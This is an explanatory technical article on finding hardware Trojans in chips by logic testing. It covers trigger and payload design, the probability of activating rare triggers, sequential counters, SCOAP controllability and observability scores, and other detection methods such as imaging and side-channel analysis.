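# Detecting hardware Trojans by logic testing: test pattern generation, controllability and observability, and the search for rare triggers

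## Hardware Trojans and testing by input vectors

A hardware Trojan is a malicious modification of an electronic circuit. Its trigger is a condition that rarely arises inside the circuit, and its payload is the harmful effect that follows once the condition holds. Until then the chip behaves as its designers intended, so it tends to pass ordinary checks. One way to look for Trojans is logic testing, in which a tester applies inputs to the circuit and compares its outputs with those of a trusted version. Choosing the inputs is the hard part, because an input that doesn't meet the trigger condition produces the same output with or without the Trojan.

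Concern about these attacks grew as chip companies outsourced manufacturing. According to *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019), the US government in 2005 named the untrusted foundry, the factory that makes the chip, as the most significant weakness in the microelectronics supply chain.

### From gates to a finished chip

A digital chip computes with signals that are either 0 or 1. Its basic parts are gates, which each produce one output from a few inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and an inverter outputs the opposite of its one input. The wires between gates are the circuit's nodes, and each node carries one value at a time. Most chips also contain flip-flops, which each store one bit and update at a tick of the chip's clock. A netlist lists every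 gate and flip-flop in the circuit and the connections between them.

Engineers usually describe in code how data should move between the chip's registers, and a synthesis program turns that description into a netlist of standard cells, which are ready-made gates from a library. Other tools then place the cells and route the wires, producing a layout file with the geometry of every transistor and connection. The design company sends this file to a foundry, which makes masks from it and processes the silicon.

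Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) divide a chip's life into eight stages, from concept to end of life, in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They conclude that an attacker can insert a Trojan circuit during only three of these stages: design, integration (when a company combines its own blocks with bought ones), and manufacturing.

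Several parties have access during those stages. *Design for Assurance* (2023) considers the supplier of a bought-in design block, who can add undocumented functions before delivery. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) also treats contractors who add test circuitry as potential attackers, since they see the whole design. Trojans can also be inserted through design tools, and *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging* (2020) cites earlier work that demonstrated this at various stages of the tool flow. One person with access to the layout files, at the foundry or on the way there, may be enough to insert a Trojan. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who only swaps one standard cell for another from the same library, which requires no unusual manufacturing step.

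Rekhi and colleagues regard the designer as the strongest adversary because someone who knows the circuit's internals can choose a very rare condition as the trigger, whereas a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout. On their severity scale, collusion among all the relevant parties scores 10, dropping to 8 without the manufacturer and 6 without the designer. The scale only ranks the threats. The cell swaps that Dorschel and colleagues describe weaken part of the reasoning behind it, since a swap adds no hardware.

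Jain, Zhou and Guin point out in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* that production tests usually run at the foundry, so an attacker there can read the test patterns and design a Trojan that none of them activates. A test for Trojans inserted at the foundry therefore needs inputs that the foundry has not seen and a tester whom the design company trusts.

### Trigger and payload

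In 2009 Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, in *MERO*, illustrated the structure of a Trojan with a small example. Take four nodes of a circuit, a, b, c and S. The attacker wants S to carry a wrong value when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, and at no other time. A simple way to get this is an AND gate that receives the inverse of a together with b and c. Its output is 1 in exactly one of the eight possible combinations. An exclusive-OR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, then merges that output with S, so that the rest of the circuit receives

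$$S^{*} = S \oplus (\lnot a \land b \land c)$$

in place of S. In seven combinations S* equals S. In the eighth it is the opposite.

The trigger here is the joint condition on a, b and c, and the payload is the flipping of S. The trigger width, q, is the number of nodes that must take their rare values together, so here q = 3. These nodes are inside the circuit, not pins of the chip. A tester could try all eight combinations of three pins almost instantly. To set three internal nodes, the tester has to find an input that produces all three values at once through the logic in front of them, without knowing which three nodes the attacker chose.

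A Trojan of this kind is combinational. It has no memory, so its behaviour depends only on the present values of its trigger nodes. A sequential Trojan contains memory elements and requires a series of events. In the sequential example of Chakraborty and colleagues, a 3-bit counter advances by one each time a = 1 and b = 0 at a clock tick, and S becomes incorrect when the counter reaches a particular value. A 3-bit counter has eight states, so the condition may have to occur as many as eight times, and one occurrence produces no visible error. Jain and colleagues describe a variant in which a single occurrence starts the counter and the clock then advances it, so the malfunction follows after a delay.

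Trojans can also be analogue. One design stores charge on a capacitor each time a nearby wire switches, and activates when the capacitor's voltage passes a threshold. Chakraborty and colleagues exclude analogue Trojans because their method works only with logic values.

Payloads vary as much as triggers do. In one example from *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), a rare condition switches secret data onto an output of the chip. Comparing outputs can catch this payload, but not one that leaks data by radio and leaves every output correct, however often the tester activates the trigger. Some Trojans have no trigger and are always active. *Design for Assurance* sets these aside on the ground that routine testing should expose them.

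### What a logic test needs

A test vector is one assignment of 0s and 1s to all the inputs a tester can set. To use one, the tester must be able to read the outputs and compare them with the correct outputs from a golden reference, which is a trusted design, model or chip. A simulation of a trusted netlist is enough. Chips from the same production line differ slightly in speed and power consumption, but working chips still give the same outputs for the same vector. For this reason, Chakraborty and colleagues call logic testing extremely reliable under manufacturing variation and measurement noise, and consider it suited to Trojans of only a few gates.

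Circuits with flip-flops are harder to test because their output depends on earlier inputs as well as the present one. The usual remedy is full scan, test circuitry that links all the flip-flops into one or more chains. In scan mode, the tester shifts chosen bits into the chains. The chip then runs in normal mode for one clock tick, in which the logic computes from those bits and the flip-flops capture the results. Finally, the tester shifts the results out. Each flip-flop serves as an extra input and an extra output, so the tester can treat the circuit as if it had no memory. Chakraborty and colleagues assume full scan for their benchmark circuits with flip-flops, as do Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2022) in *DETERRENT*.

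The full-scan assumption covers only the original flip-flops. Jain and colleagues argue that an attacker who adds a counter will keep it off the scan chain, because extra elements on the chain would make the chip fail its manufacturing test and turn the sequential Trojan into a combinational one. In the example with the counter, full scan therefore lets the tester set a and b freely, but not the counter.

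A vector exposes a Trojan only if all the trigger nodes take their rare values (activation) and the resulting error travels from the payload node to an output or a scan-chain flip-flop, where the tester can read it (propagation). If S* in the example feeds an AND gate whose other input is 0, the gate outputs 0 whether S* is right or wrong, and the error goes no further. The vector therefore has to produce a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1 while keeping the later gates in a state that lets the error through.

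### Trigger coverage and Trojan coverage

Researchers cannot compare sets of test vectors by trying them on every possible Trojan, because there are too many. Chakraborty and colleagues use the example of c880, a small public benchmark circuit with 451 gates. If a trigger uses four nodes, this circuit has about 10⁹ possible triggers, and about 10¹¹ possible Trojans when the choice of which node to corrupt is included.

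They therefore work with a random sample. First they simulate the clean circuit with random inputs and list its rare nodes, those that take one of their two values with a probability no higher than a chosen rareness threshold, written θ. They form each sampled Trojan by drawing q rare nodes as the trigger and one node as the target of the payload. A commercial test-generation program then weeds out the Trojans whose trigger no input can satisfy. Finally they simulate the test set against those that remain and compute two shares:

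$$\text{trigger coverage} = \frac{\text{sampled Trojans activated}}{\text{sampled Trojans}}$$

$$\text{Trojan coverage} = \frac{\text{sampled Trojans activated and visible at an output}}{\text{sampled Trojans}}$$

The estimates settled at nearly 100,000 samples on two trial circuits, so the experiments used that number, but only 10,000 for the larger circuits that contain flip-flops.

Trojan coverage cannot exceed trigger coverage and can be much lower. The benchmark circuit c2670 has 1,010 nodes, 297 of them rare at θ = 0.2. On this circuit, 100,000 random vectors activated 92.56% of the sampled four-node triggers but exposed only 30.32% of the Trojans. This is an extreme case. Across the eight circuits in the study, the same number of random vectors averaged 88.73% trigger coverage and 72.30% Trojan coverage. Still, a test set can activate more than 90% of the triggers and miss most of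 the Trojans, so it matters which of the two measures a reported figure refers to.

### Suspect netlists and altered chips

Testers work in two quite different situations, and a method that suits one may be useless in the other.

In one case, a company has received a design block or netlist from outside and suspects that it already contains a Trojan. Any Trojan gates are in the file, so the tester can search for them, simulate them and aim vectors at any node that looks odd. But the tester may lack a reliable description of correct behaviour. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* assumes that the buyer knows only the high-level function of a purchased block, so there may be no golden netlist to compare it with.

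In the other situation, the netlist is clean and someone alters the chip later, usually at the foundry. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* states this assumption in its simplest form, that every step is trustworthy except those the foundry performs. Gohil and colleagues call it the standard threat model of logic testing. The tester can get the correct output for any vector from the clean netlist, but must also generate all the vectors from it, with no trace of the Trojan to work from. This is why most methods are statistical and concentrate on rare nodes, which are the most likely to be used in a trigger.

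Two recent lines of work show where this second set of assumptions fails. Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, put the Trojan inside the standard cells, as a compromised library supplier could. The synthesis program treats the altered cells as genuine and produces a netlist identical to a clean one. On four designs, neither 100,000 random vectors nor two test-generation methods aimed at rare nodes detected these Trojans. The right inputs would still make a chip built from such cells produce an error, because the researchers kept only Trojans whose effect can reach an observable point. But the trigger condition is inside a cell, so the netlist shows no node for a test generator to target. The trigger was also a sequence of events, which is hard to test for anyway, and the experiment does not separate that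 difficulty from the effect of hiding the Trojan in a cell.

Finished chips bought on the open market pose a different problem because the buyer has no netlist of any kind. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) cite a 2022 report according to which about 98% of the microelectronic components in defence applications are such chips. They look for rare events in a processor of the same or a similar type with a publicly available design, and have a language model write programs that cause those events on the purchased chip.

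### Ways of choosing the vectors

The simplest approach is random testing, which applies many arbitrary vectors and relies on chance to satisfy the trigger. Fault-oriented testing reuses the vectors that manufacturers compute to find production defects, such as a node stuck at 0 or 1. Repeated excitation, the idea behind MERO, selects vectors until every rare node has taken its rare value at least N times, expecting that combinations of rare values will also occur. Joint solving targets those combinations directly. In *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans*, Lyu and Mishra (2021) group rare values that can occur together and compute a single vector for the whole group. Learned or guided search uses the results of earlier attempts to decide what to try next. In *Improved Test Pattern Generation for Hardware Trojan Detection*, Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues use a genetic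 algorithm, which creates new vectors from the most successful ones, while Gohil and colleagues train a program by trial and reward to assemble large groups of compatible rare values.

### Other ways of finding a Trojan

Static netlist analysis examines the circuit description without running it. According to *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, it can flag parts of the circuit where many signals feed a single condition and where the result can reach an output. A great advantage is that the trigger doesn't have to fire, but the Trojan has to be in the netlist, so the method can't detect Trojans added at the foundry or inside library cells. Large designs are also a problem. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) planted Trojan-like patterns in industrial-scale netlists, which have hundreds of thousands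 to millions of nodes and are much larger than the commonly used public benchmarks. Representative machine-learning detectors failed to find the patterns.

Imaging compares the physical chip with the layout file. At high resolution, it needs an electron microscope, expensive equipment and many hours of work, and it usually destroys the sample. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) considers a foundry that alters only some chips in a batch. A laboratory that takes apart a sample from such a batch may well pick a clean chip and miss the altered ones. Logic testing leaves the chip intact, so a tester can apply it to every chip.

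Microscope inspection works well when it examines the right chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) describes a trial on four chips with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. The researchers could not tamper with finished chips, so they changed the design files afterwards and checked whether an algorithm could find the mismatches. It found 37 of 40, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. Dorschel and colleagues later reanalysed the same images with a better comparison method and found every change. However, they also found that all four cell libraries contained pairs of cells that compute different functions but look the same, or nearly the same, from the back of the chip. Most of these pairs are logical opposites, such as an inverter and a buffer (which passes its input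 on unchanged). They used such pairs to build a working backdoor in a small processor. More sensitive imaging might distinguish some of the pairs, but they expect it to be costly across a whole chip.

Jain and colleagues describe a less invasive optical method, in which an infrared laser maps the active flip-flops through the back of a working chip, once in normal operation and once in scan mode. A flip-flop that appears only in the first map is not on the scan chain and is therefore suspect. The method finds sequential Trojans without activating them and leaves the chip usable, but it cannot detect combinational Trojans because they contain no flip-flops.

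Side-channel analysis uses measurements such as power and delay to look for physical traces of extra circuitry. Some activity in the Trojan can be enough for detection, even if no error reaches an output. Most side-channel methods need a reference measurement from chips known to be clean, or a good model of such chips, and when the foundry is the suspect there may be no clean chip. Small Trojans are also hard to detect because natural variation between chips masks them. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, side-channel methods work better than logic testing for Trojans larger than about 0.1% of the chip's area. The ten altered cells that Saravanan and colleagues placed in an encryption circuit of 160,756 gates added only 0.03% to its area and 0.02% to its power. Delay can be more sensitive than power. The *LASCA* method, which uses delay, can reveal a single added gate if the gate lies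 on a path whose timing the tester measures.

Test vectors that excite rare nodes also make a Trojan easier to detect by its power consumption, even when no wrong value reaches an output. A Trojan draws more current when its trigger nodes are switching than when it is idle.

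## What makes a rare trigger hard to activate

The signal probability of a node is the chance that it carries a 1 when each circuit input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In *Design for Trust Utilizing Rareness Reduction*, Jayasena and Mishra define the rareness of a signal as the smaller of its probabilities of being 0 and being 1. A node that carries a 1 in 90% of vectors has a rareness of 0.1, and its rare value is 0.

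An AND gate with two random inputs outputs 1 with probability 0.25. If its output and a third random input feed a second AND gate, that gate outputs 1 with probability 0.125. If the second gate is an OR gate instead, its less likely output is 0, with probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, which is less rare than a 1 from the first gate.

Multiplying gate by gate like this is correct only when the inputs of each gate are independent. One of Jayasena and Mishra's examples doesn't meet this condition. In the circuit X = (CB + AC̄)A + DA, where + means OR and the bar means NOT, they calculate a probability of 0.22 for the AND gate that joins the bracket to A. But A also appears inside the bracket, and counting the eight combinations of A, B and C gives 3/8, or 0.375. The rarest nodes in this circuit have a probability of 0.25, so the simplification that they say raises the minimum from 0.22 to 0.25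 leaves it unchanged. In their experiments on complete designs, they avoid this error by counting values in a simulation.

Simulation is the usual way to estimate how often a node takes a given value. Chakraborty and colleagues counted node values over 100,000 random vectors, and Lyu and Mishra used a million for their two largest designs. A value with a true probability of one in a million has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 100,000 vectors, which would give it the same count of zero as a value the node can never take.

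The estimate also depends on the inputs. Hasan and colleagues run benchmark programs on a reference processor instead of applying random vectors. They measure how often the number carried by a bus, which is a bundle of wires, changes from one clock cycle to the next. A signal that is rare in those programs may be common in others.

### The chance that rare values coincide

Let $p_i$ be the probability of the rare value at trigger node $i$. If the q trigger nodes are independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the others, a random vector satisfies the whole trigger with probability

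$$p = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_q \le \theta^q$$

because no $p_i$ exceeds the rareness threshold θ. The chance that T random vectors all miss is $(1-p)^T$. For a 95% chance of at least one activation, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

$$T = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The table shows the result for nodes exactly at the threshold, with a tester who applies a million vectors per second.

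| θ | q | p | Vectors for a 95% chance | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁴ | 0.03 seconds |
| 0.1 | 8 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 5 minutes |
| 0.1 | 16 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 950 years |
| 0.005 | 8 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ | 243,000 years |

A million vectors per second is a high estimate for a chip with scan chains. Loading a chain of 1,000 flip-flops takes 1,000 clock cycles, so at 100 MHz the tester applies 100,000 vectors per second, and the times in the table become ten times longer.

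The last row matches the triggers that Lyu and Mishra sampled in a memory controller and a small processor. A million random vectors activated none of the 1,000 triggers in either design.

The threshold θ is only an upper limit, and many rare nodes take their rare values much less often. Four independent nodes at exactly θ = 0.2 would all take their rare values together about 160 times in 100,000 random vectors. On the benchmark circuit s15850, however, Chakraborty and colleagues found that 100,000 random vectors activated only 48.10% of the sampled four-node triggers at that threshold.

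### How many triggers are possible

In the 451-gate circuit c880, the number of ways to choose four trigger nodes is

$$\binom{451}{4} = \frac{451 \times 450 \times 449 \times 448}{24} \approx 1.7 \times 10^9$$

The count of 1.7 billion four-node sets agrees with the estimate from Chakraborty and colleagues. Lyu and Mishra put the number of four-node triggers in the same circuit at about 10¹¹. Letting each node take either value multiplies the count of sets by 16, to 2.7 × 10¹⁰, which is still below their figure. Multiplying the 1.7 billion sets by the 447 remaining nodes, any of which could be the payload's target, gives 7.6 × 10¹¹. Lyu and Mishra's figure is therefore probably a count of complete Trojans.

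An attacker who uses only rare nodes at their rare values has far fewer possible triggers to choose from. Gohil and colleagues give the example of a design with 150 rare nodes, which has about 20 million sets of four. The number of sets depends heavily on the rareness threshold θ. In c2670, the 297 rare nodes at θ = 0.2 form 318 million sets of four, but Lyu and Mishra counted only 43 rare nodes at θ = 0.1, which form 123,410 sets. They aimed for around 1,000 rare nodes per design where possible. A design with 1,000 rare nodes has about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ sets of eight, too many to generate a separate test vector for each.

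The number of vectors needed is smaller than these counts, though, because one vector can activate many triggers. A vector that sets 50 rare nodes to their rare values at once activates all 230,300 four-node triggers that can be built from them. Such a vector exists only if the nodes' requirements are compatible.

### Nodes that share inputs

Nodes in a real circuit are seldom independent, since the same inputs feed many of them. Suppose a node M is 1 only when seven particular inputs are all 1, which has a probability of 1/128. Four other nodes each combine M with a further input of their own through an AND gate, so each is 1 with probability 1/256. All four are 1 together when the eleven inputs are all 1, which happens in one vector out of 2,048. The product rule, which treats the nodes as independent, gives about one in 4.3 billion, so it underestimates the chance of activating a trigger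 built from these four nodes by a factor of about two million.

Conflicting requirements have the opposite effect. Lyu and Mishra illustrate this with a circuit that has five inputs and four candidate trigger nodes. Each node takes its listed value with probability 1/4.

| Node | Function | Value needed | Inputs that produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ OR x₄ | 0 | x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 0 |
| B | x₂ AND NOT x₃ | 1 | x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0 |
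| C | NOT (x₃ OR x₄) | 1 | x₃ = 0 and x₄ = 0 |
| D | x₅ OR (x₃ equals x₄) | 0 | x₅ = 0 and x₃ differs from x₄ |

The product rule gives C and D a joint probability of 1/16, but the true value is zero because C requires x₃ and x₄ to be equal and D requires them to differ. Checking pairs does not find every conflict. A, B and D are compatible two at a time, but A and B together force both x₃ and x₄ to 0, which rules out D. The product rule can also underestimate a joint probability. In the same circuit, A, B and C all hold exactly when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 and x₄ = 0, so their joint probability is 1/16, not the 1/64 that the rule gives.

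Lyu and Mishra's measurements allow a rough test of how far off the rule is in larger circuits. With eight nodes at θ = 0.1, the rule gives every trigger an activation probability of 10⁻⁸ or less, so 100,000 random vectors should activate at most about 0.1% of the sampled triggers. The vectors activated all of them on the circuit s35932, 18.9% on c6288 and 1.1% on c5315, but none on c7552, s13207 or s15850. Lyu and Mishra attribute the s35932 result to the large number of rare signals that a single vector can satisfy there. They also discarded impossible triggers when sampling, which raised the average probability of the rest and accounts for part of the excess.

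So the rule can underestimate the chance of activation by a factor of thousands. This doesn't help the tester much, because an attacker with the netlist can run the same simulations and avoid sets of nodes that often reach their trigger values together.

### Triggers that need several events

Sequential Trojans add a wait for repeated events. Let p now be the probability that one vector causes the event to which the Trojan responds. The first event takes 1/p random vectors on average. A counter that keeps its value between events and needs k of them takes k/p. But the Trojan may instead return to its starting state whenever the event fails to occur, so that it needs k events in a row. The average wait is then

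$$W = \frac{1-p^k}{p^k(1-p)} \approx \frac{1}{p^k}$$

Suppose a Trojan activates after its trigger condition has occurred k = 4 times, and each random test vector has probability p = 10⁻⁴ of producing that condition. If the counter keeps its count between occurrences, activating the Trojan takes 40,000 vectors on average, or 0.04 seconds at a million vectors per second. If the counter resets whenever a vector misses the condition, the four occurrences must be consecutive, which takes about 10¹⁶ vectors, or 317 years at the same rate.

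Chakraborty and colleagues measured the milder effect of counters. On s15850, 100,000 random vectors activated 94.20% of two-node triggers without a counter, 76.64% with an 8-state counter and 48.59% with a 32-state counter. On s35932, the vectors activated every trigger at every counter size, presumably because the events were common enough. None of these Trojans could return to an earlier state, and the researchers note that coverage may change for Trojans that can.

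A tester can offset some of this by applying each vector k times in a row. If every step needs the same condition, one vector that satisfies it completes the sequence. This makes the test k times longer, but still far shorter than one that needs about 1/pᵏ vectors. With scan chains, however, shifting in the next vector disturbs the internal nodes between repetitions, so a Trojan that resets at any missed clock tick will start over. Repetition also fails when each step has a different condition, because the tester then needs the right vectors in the right order.

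A trigger that needs several inputs in a fixed order isn't necessarily much harder to activate than one that needs a single input. Slayback (2015), in *A Computer Scientist's Evaluation of Publically Available Hardware Trojan Benchmarks*, traced the triggers of sample Trojans from Trust-Hub, a public collection that Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, describes as the de facto standard for evaluating detection methods. Many of these Trojans are in a circuit for AES, a cipher that encrypts 128 bits at a time. The trigger of AES-T500 needs four particular 128-bit inputs in order, but it stores its progress and allows any number of other inputs in between, so random testing would take four times as long as for one such input. If a wrong input reset the sequence, the expected wait would rise from about 2¹³⁰ inputs to about 2⁵¹².

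Some counters advance without any rare event. AES-T900 counts every encryption and activates after 2¹²⁸ − 1 of them. At a billion encryptions per second, that takes about 10²² years, too long for an attacker to use the Trojan or a tester to see it activate. A 48-bit counter that advances at each tick of a 1 GHz clock would be more practical for an attacker. It fills up after 78 hours, and eight more bits extend the delay to 2.3 years. No choice of test vectors makes the counter advance faster, and a production test of a few seconds ends long before it fills up.

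### From activation to a visible error

Let r be the probability that the payload's error reaches an output or a scan-chain flip-flop, given that the trigger condition holds. If each vector meets that condition with probability p, it exposes the Trojan with probability pr, so the tester needs about 3/(pr) vectors instead of 3/p. If the error has to pass through three AND gates in a row, and their other inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, r is 1/8 and the test needs eight times as many vectors.

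The trigger can also block the error's path to an output. Suppose the trigger requires b = 1, and the error can reach an output only through an AND gate whose other input is the inverse of b. That input is 0 whenever the Trojan is active, so r is zero. Something similar may explain what Chakraborty and colleagues found on s35932. Their random and purpose-made vectors both activated all the sampled two-node triggers but exposed only 93.56% of the Trojans, and this share was the same for every counter size. More activations evidently didn't help, so the remaining errors probably had no open path to an output.

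A Trojan that stays active after its trigger condition has passed is easier to detect, because every later vector gives the error another chance to reach an output. AES-T700 stays active until a reset, but it produces no wrong output because its payload leaks eight bits of the key through power consumption. According to Slayback, none of the AES Trojans in the collection changes the encrypted output, so r is zero for a test that only compares outputs.

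Other payloads must change the output to work. *A Novel Tampering Attack on AES Cores* (2020) describes a sequential Trojan that alters the data entering one of the cipher's internal rounds. The attacker calculates the secret key from the resulting wrong output, which a tester who activated the Trojan could also see.

### A trigger that compares the input with a secret value

The simple trigger in AES-T700 compares the 128-bit plaintext with one fixed value. Each bit of a random plaintext is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so none of the nodes that the trigger reads is rare. Yet the probability that all 128 bits match is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A tester who never repeats an input needs 2¹²⁷ attempts on average, which would take about 5 × 10²⁴ years at a million attempts per second.

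Whether a tester can try every input depends largely on the trigger's width. Another Trojan in the collection, basicRSA-T100, outputs the exponent, which may be part of a private key, when a 32-bit input matches a fixed value. At the same speed, a tester could apply all 2³² inputs in 72 minutes.

A tester who has only a clean netlist can't read the trigger value from it, and can't use rarity to find it either. In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Exhaustive Testing*, Lesperance and colleagues point out that all the data bits of a cipher are equally easy to control, so methods that favour hard-to-control nodes provide no basis for choosing one bit pattern over another.

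The published example Trojans are easier to activate than a real attacker's would be. The trigger value in AES-T700 also appears as a sample input in the US standard that defines AES, so a routine check against the standard's examples would activate the Trojan. AES-T400 is meant to activate when all 128 input bits are 1, but Slayback found that a coding error makes it activate at every reset. An attacker could avoid both weaknesses by picking a random value and coding the comparison correctly.

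The difficulty isn't specific to ciphers. Suppose the attacker picks at random a fraction f of all possible inputs and makes the chip give wrong outputs on those. Whatever T inputs the tester applies, they all miss with a probability of about $(1-f)^T$. That is 37% for f = 1/T and 95% for f = 0.05/T. Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, in *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, prove a version of this limit for testers who can also compare several copies of the chip. (The first author is not the Chakraborty of *MERO*.)

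If a chip passes T random tests, the tester can be 95% confident that it errs on less than about 3/T of inputs drawn in the same way. After a billion tests, that bound is three in a billion. A Trojan with a 128-bit trigger errs on about three inputs in 10³⁹, so no feasible number of input tests can rule it out. Anyone who knows the trigger value can still supply it at will, and for a cipher a single wrong output may be enough to reveal the key.

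A design can make testing more informative by preventing the attacker from supplying the value chosen as the trigger. *Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) combines testing with input scrambling, which randomises the data before the untrusted components process it. The paper uses the number of tests to derive a guarantee on the number of correct runs. This requires a redundant design with several communicating components, some of which must be trustworthy.

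### Limits on the attacker

An attacker needs a trigger that can occur in use. This rules out impossible combinations and counters like the one in AES-T900, but the trigger can still be very rare. A chip with a 1 GHz clock runs for about 3 × 10¹⁶ cycles in a year. If the trigger condition has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ per cycle, the Trojan activates by chance about three times a year. A one-minute test at a million vectors per second has about a six in a billion chance of activating it. This comparison assumes that inputs in use are as varied as random ones. An attacker who can feed inputs to the chip doesn't need to rely on chance, so the probability can be as low as the trigger's width allows.

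The other constraint is trigger size. Lyu and Mishra expect attackers to use few trigger nodes, to save area and power and to escape side-channel analysis. In *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos use this assumption to cover every possible trigger up to a given width. A trigger that reads eight of 128 input bits has about 366 trillion possible combinations of positions and values. But each test vector covers one combination for each of the 1.4 trillion choices of eight positions, so a well-chosen set of vectors can be small.

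| Input bits in the trigger | Possible patterns | Vectors that cover them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32,512 | 11 |
| 4 | 170,688,000 | 112 |
| 6 | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 720 |
| 8 | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | 17,544 |

In their simulations of an AES circuit, a test set that covered a given trigger width always activated the Trojans of that width. *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits* (Kampel, Kitsos and Simos, 2022) extended the approach from detecting such Trojans to locating them, again for triggers of up to eight bits.

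Random vectors do nearly as well as the designed set at this width. A random vector matches a given eight-bit pattern with probability 1/256, so 10,000 of them have a better than 99% chance of covering all 366 trillion patterns. The designed set guarantees coverage, which matters more for short tests. Voyiatzis and colleagues found that 11 random vectors missed about 5% of the two-bit patterns. With a 1/256 chance of activation per random vector, an eight-bit input trigger isn't rare, so an attacker who wants a rare one must use more bits or rare internal nodes.

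Widening a trigger takes little hardware. Each extra bit needs one more AND gate, plus an inverter if the expected value is 0, and doubles the average wait for activation. The 128-bit comparison in AES-T700 takes 127 two-input AND gates and 64 inverters. That would be about 0.12% of the gates in the 160,756-gate encryption circuit that Saravanan and colleagues altered. Side-channel methods tend to do better than logic testing when a Trojan takes up more than about 0.1% of chip area, so this comparison would be close to that threshold, though it would be a smaller share of a larger chip. Halving the width to 64 bits roughly halves the gates, and a 95% chance of activation would still take 1.75 million years at a million random vectors per second.

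A trigger built from rare internal nodes needs fewer connections to have a low activation probability, but those nodes may be hard to reach. Popryho and colleagues observe that nodes deeper in the logic tend to be rarer, and that using them risks delays and extra wiring. They also found extremely rare nodes at modest depth, so an attacker can sometimes avoid these problems.

A trigger can also combine rare and non-rare signals. The Trust-Hub trigger s15850-T001 uses 14 signals, five of which are not rare. Lyu and Mishra's vectors activated it even though they targeted only rare signals. If the five others are independent and each has the required value half the time, one in 32 vectors that satisfy the rare part will satisfy the whole trigger. With 30 such signals instead of five, the fraction would be about one in a billion.

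## Controllability and observability

Test engineers can also find hard-to-reach nodes without simulation, by analyzing the netlist alone. This method gives every node three scores. Two measure controllability, which is how hard it is to set the node to 0 or to 1 from the circuit's inputs. The third measures observability, which is how hard it is to make a change at the node visible at an output. The controllability of a Trojan's trigger nodes affects how hard the Trojan is to activate, and the observability of its payload node affects how hard it is to propagate the Trojan's effect to an output.

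The scores usually come from SCOAP, the Sandia Controllability/Observability Analysis Program. Lawrence Goldstein published the measures in 1979, and *SCOAP* (Goldstein and Thigpen, 1980) described the program that computes them. The higher a node's controllability score, the harder the node is to control, and the same holds for observability.

### The SCOAP rules

CC0 and CC1 are the scores for setting a node to 0 and to 1, and CO is its observability score. Every circuit input starts with CC0 = CC1 = 1. The program then works towards the outputs, adding 1 at each gate. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so its CC1 is the sum of the inputs' CC1 scores, plus 1. A single 0 input is enough to make the output 0, so its CC0 is the lower of the inputs' CC0 scores, plus 1.

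Observability runs the other way. A circuit output is already visible and has CO = 0. From there the program works back towards the inputs. To make a change at one input of an AND gate visible, the tester must hold the other input at 1, so the cost of that 1 goes into the score. These are the rules for a gate with inputs a and b and output y, as *Design for Testability*, a set of lecture slides on chip testing, gives them:

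| Gate | CC0(y) | CC1(y) | CO(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | min(CC0(a), CC0(b)) + 1 | CC1(a) + CC1(b) + 1 | CO(y) + CC1(b) + 1 |
| OR | CC0(a) + CC0(b) + 1 | min(CC1(a), CC1(b)) + 1 | CO(y) + CC0(b) + 1 |
| Inverter (input a only) | CC1(a) + 1 | CC0(a) + 1 | CO(y) + 1 |

A node that feeds several gates takes the lowest observability score among its branches.

SCOAP has three more scores for circuits with flip-flops, which roughly count the clock cycles needed to control or observe a node. These scores are unnecessary with full scan, but treating every flip-flop as a free input can make a sequential trigger seem easier to activate than it is. Suppose a Trojan uses two-input AND gates to check whether all 48 bits of its counter are 1, and activates when they are. The score for activation is 95, the same as if a tester could load any value into the counter.

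### Linear scores and exponential probabilities

For example, a circuit can combine four inputs with three two-input AND gates. Two gates each take a pair of inputs, and the third takes their outputs. The controllability score for setting either of the first two gates to 1 is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the score for setting the final output to 1 is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. A random input vector sets the final output to 1 with probability 1/16.

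With 32 inputs the score is 63 and the probability is 2⁻³², or about one in 4.3 billion. For n inputs, the general result is

$$CC1 = 2n - 1, \qquad P(\text{output} = 1) = 2^{-n}$$

The score grows linearly with the number of inputs, while the probability falls exponentially. Going from four inputs to 32 makes the score nine times as high and the event 268 million times rarer.

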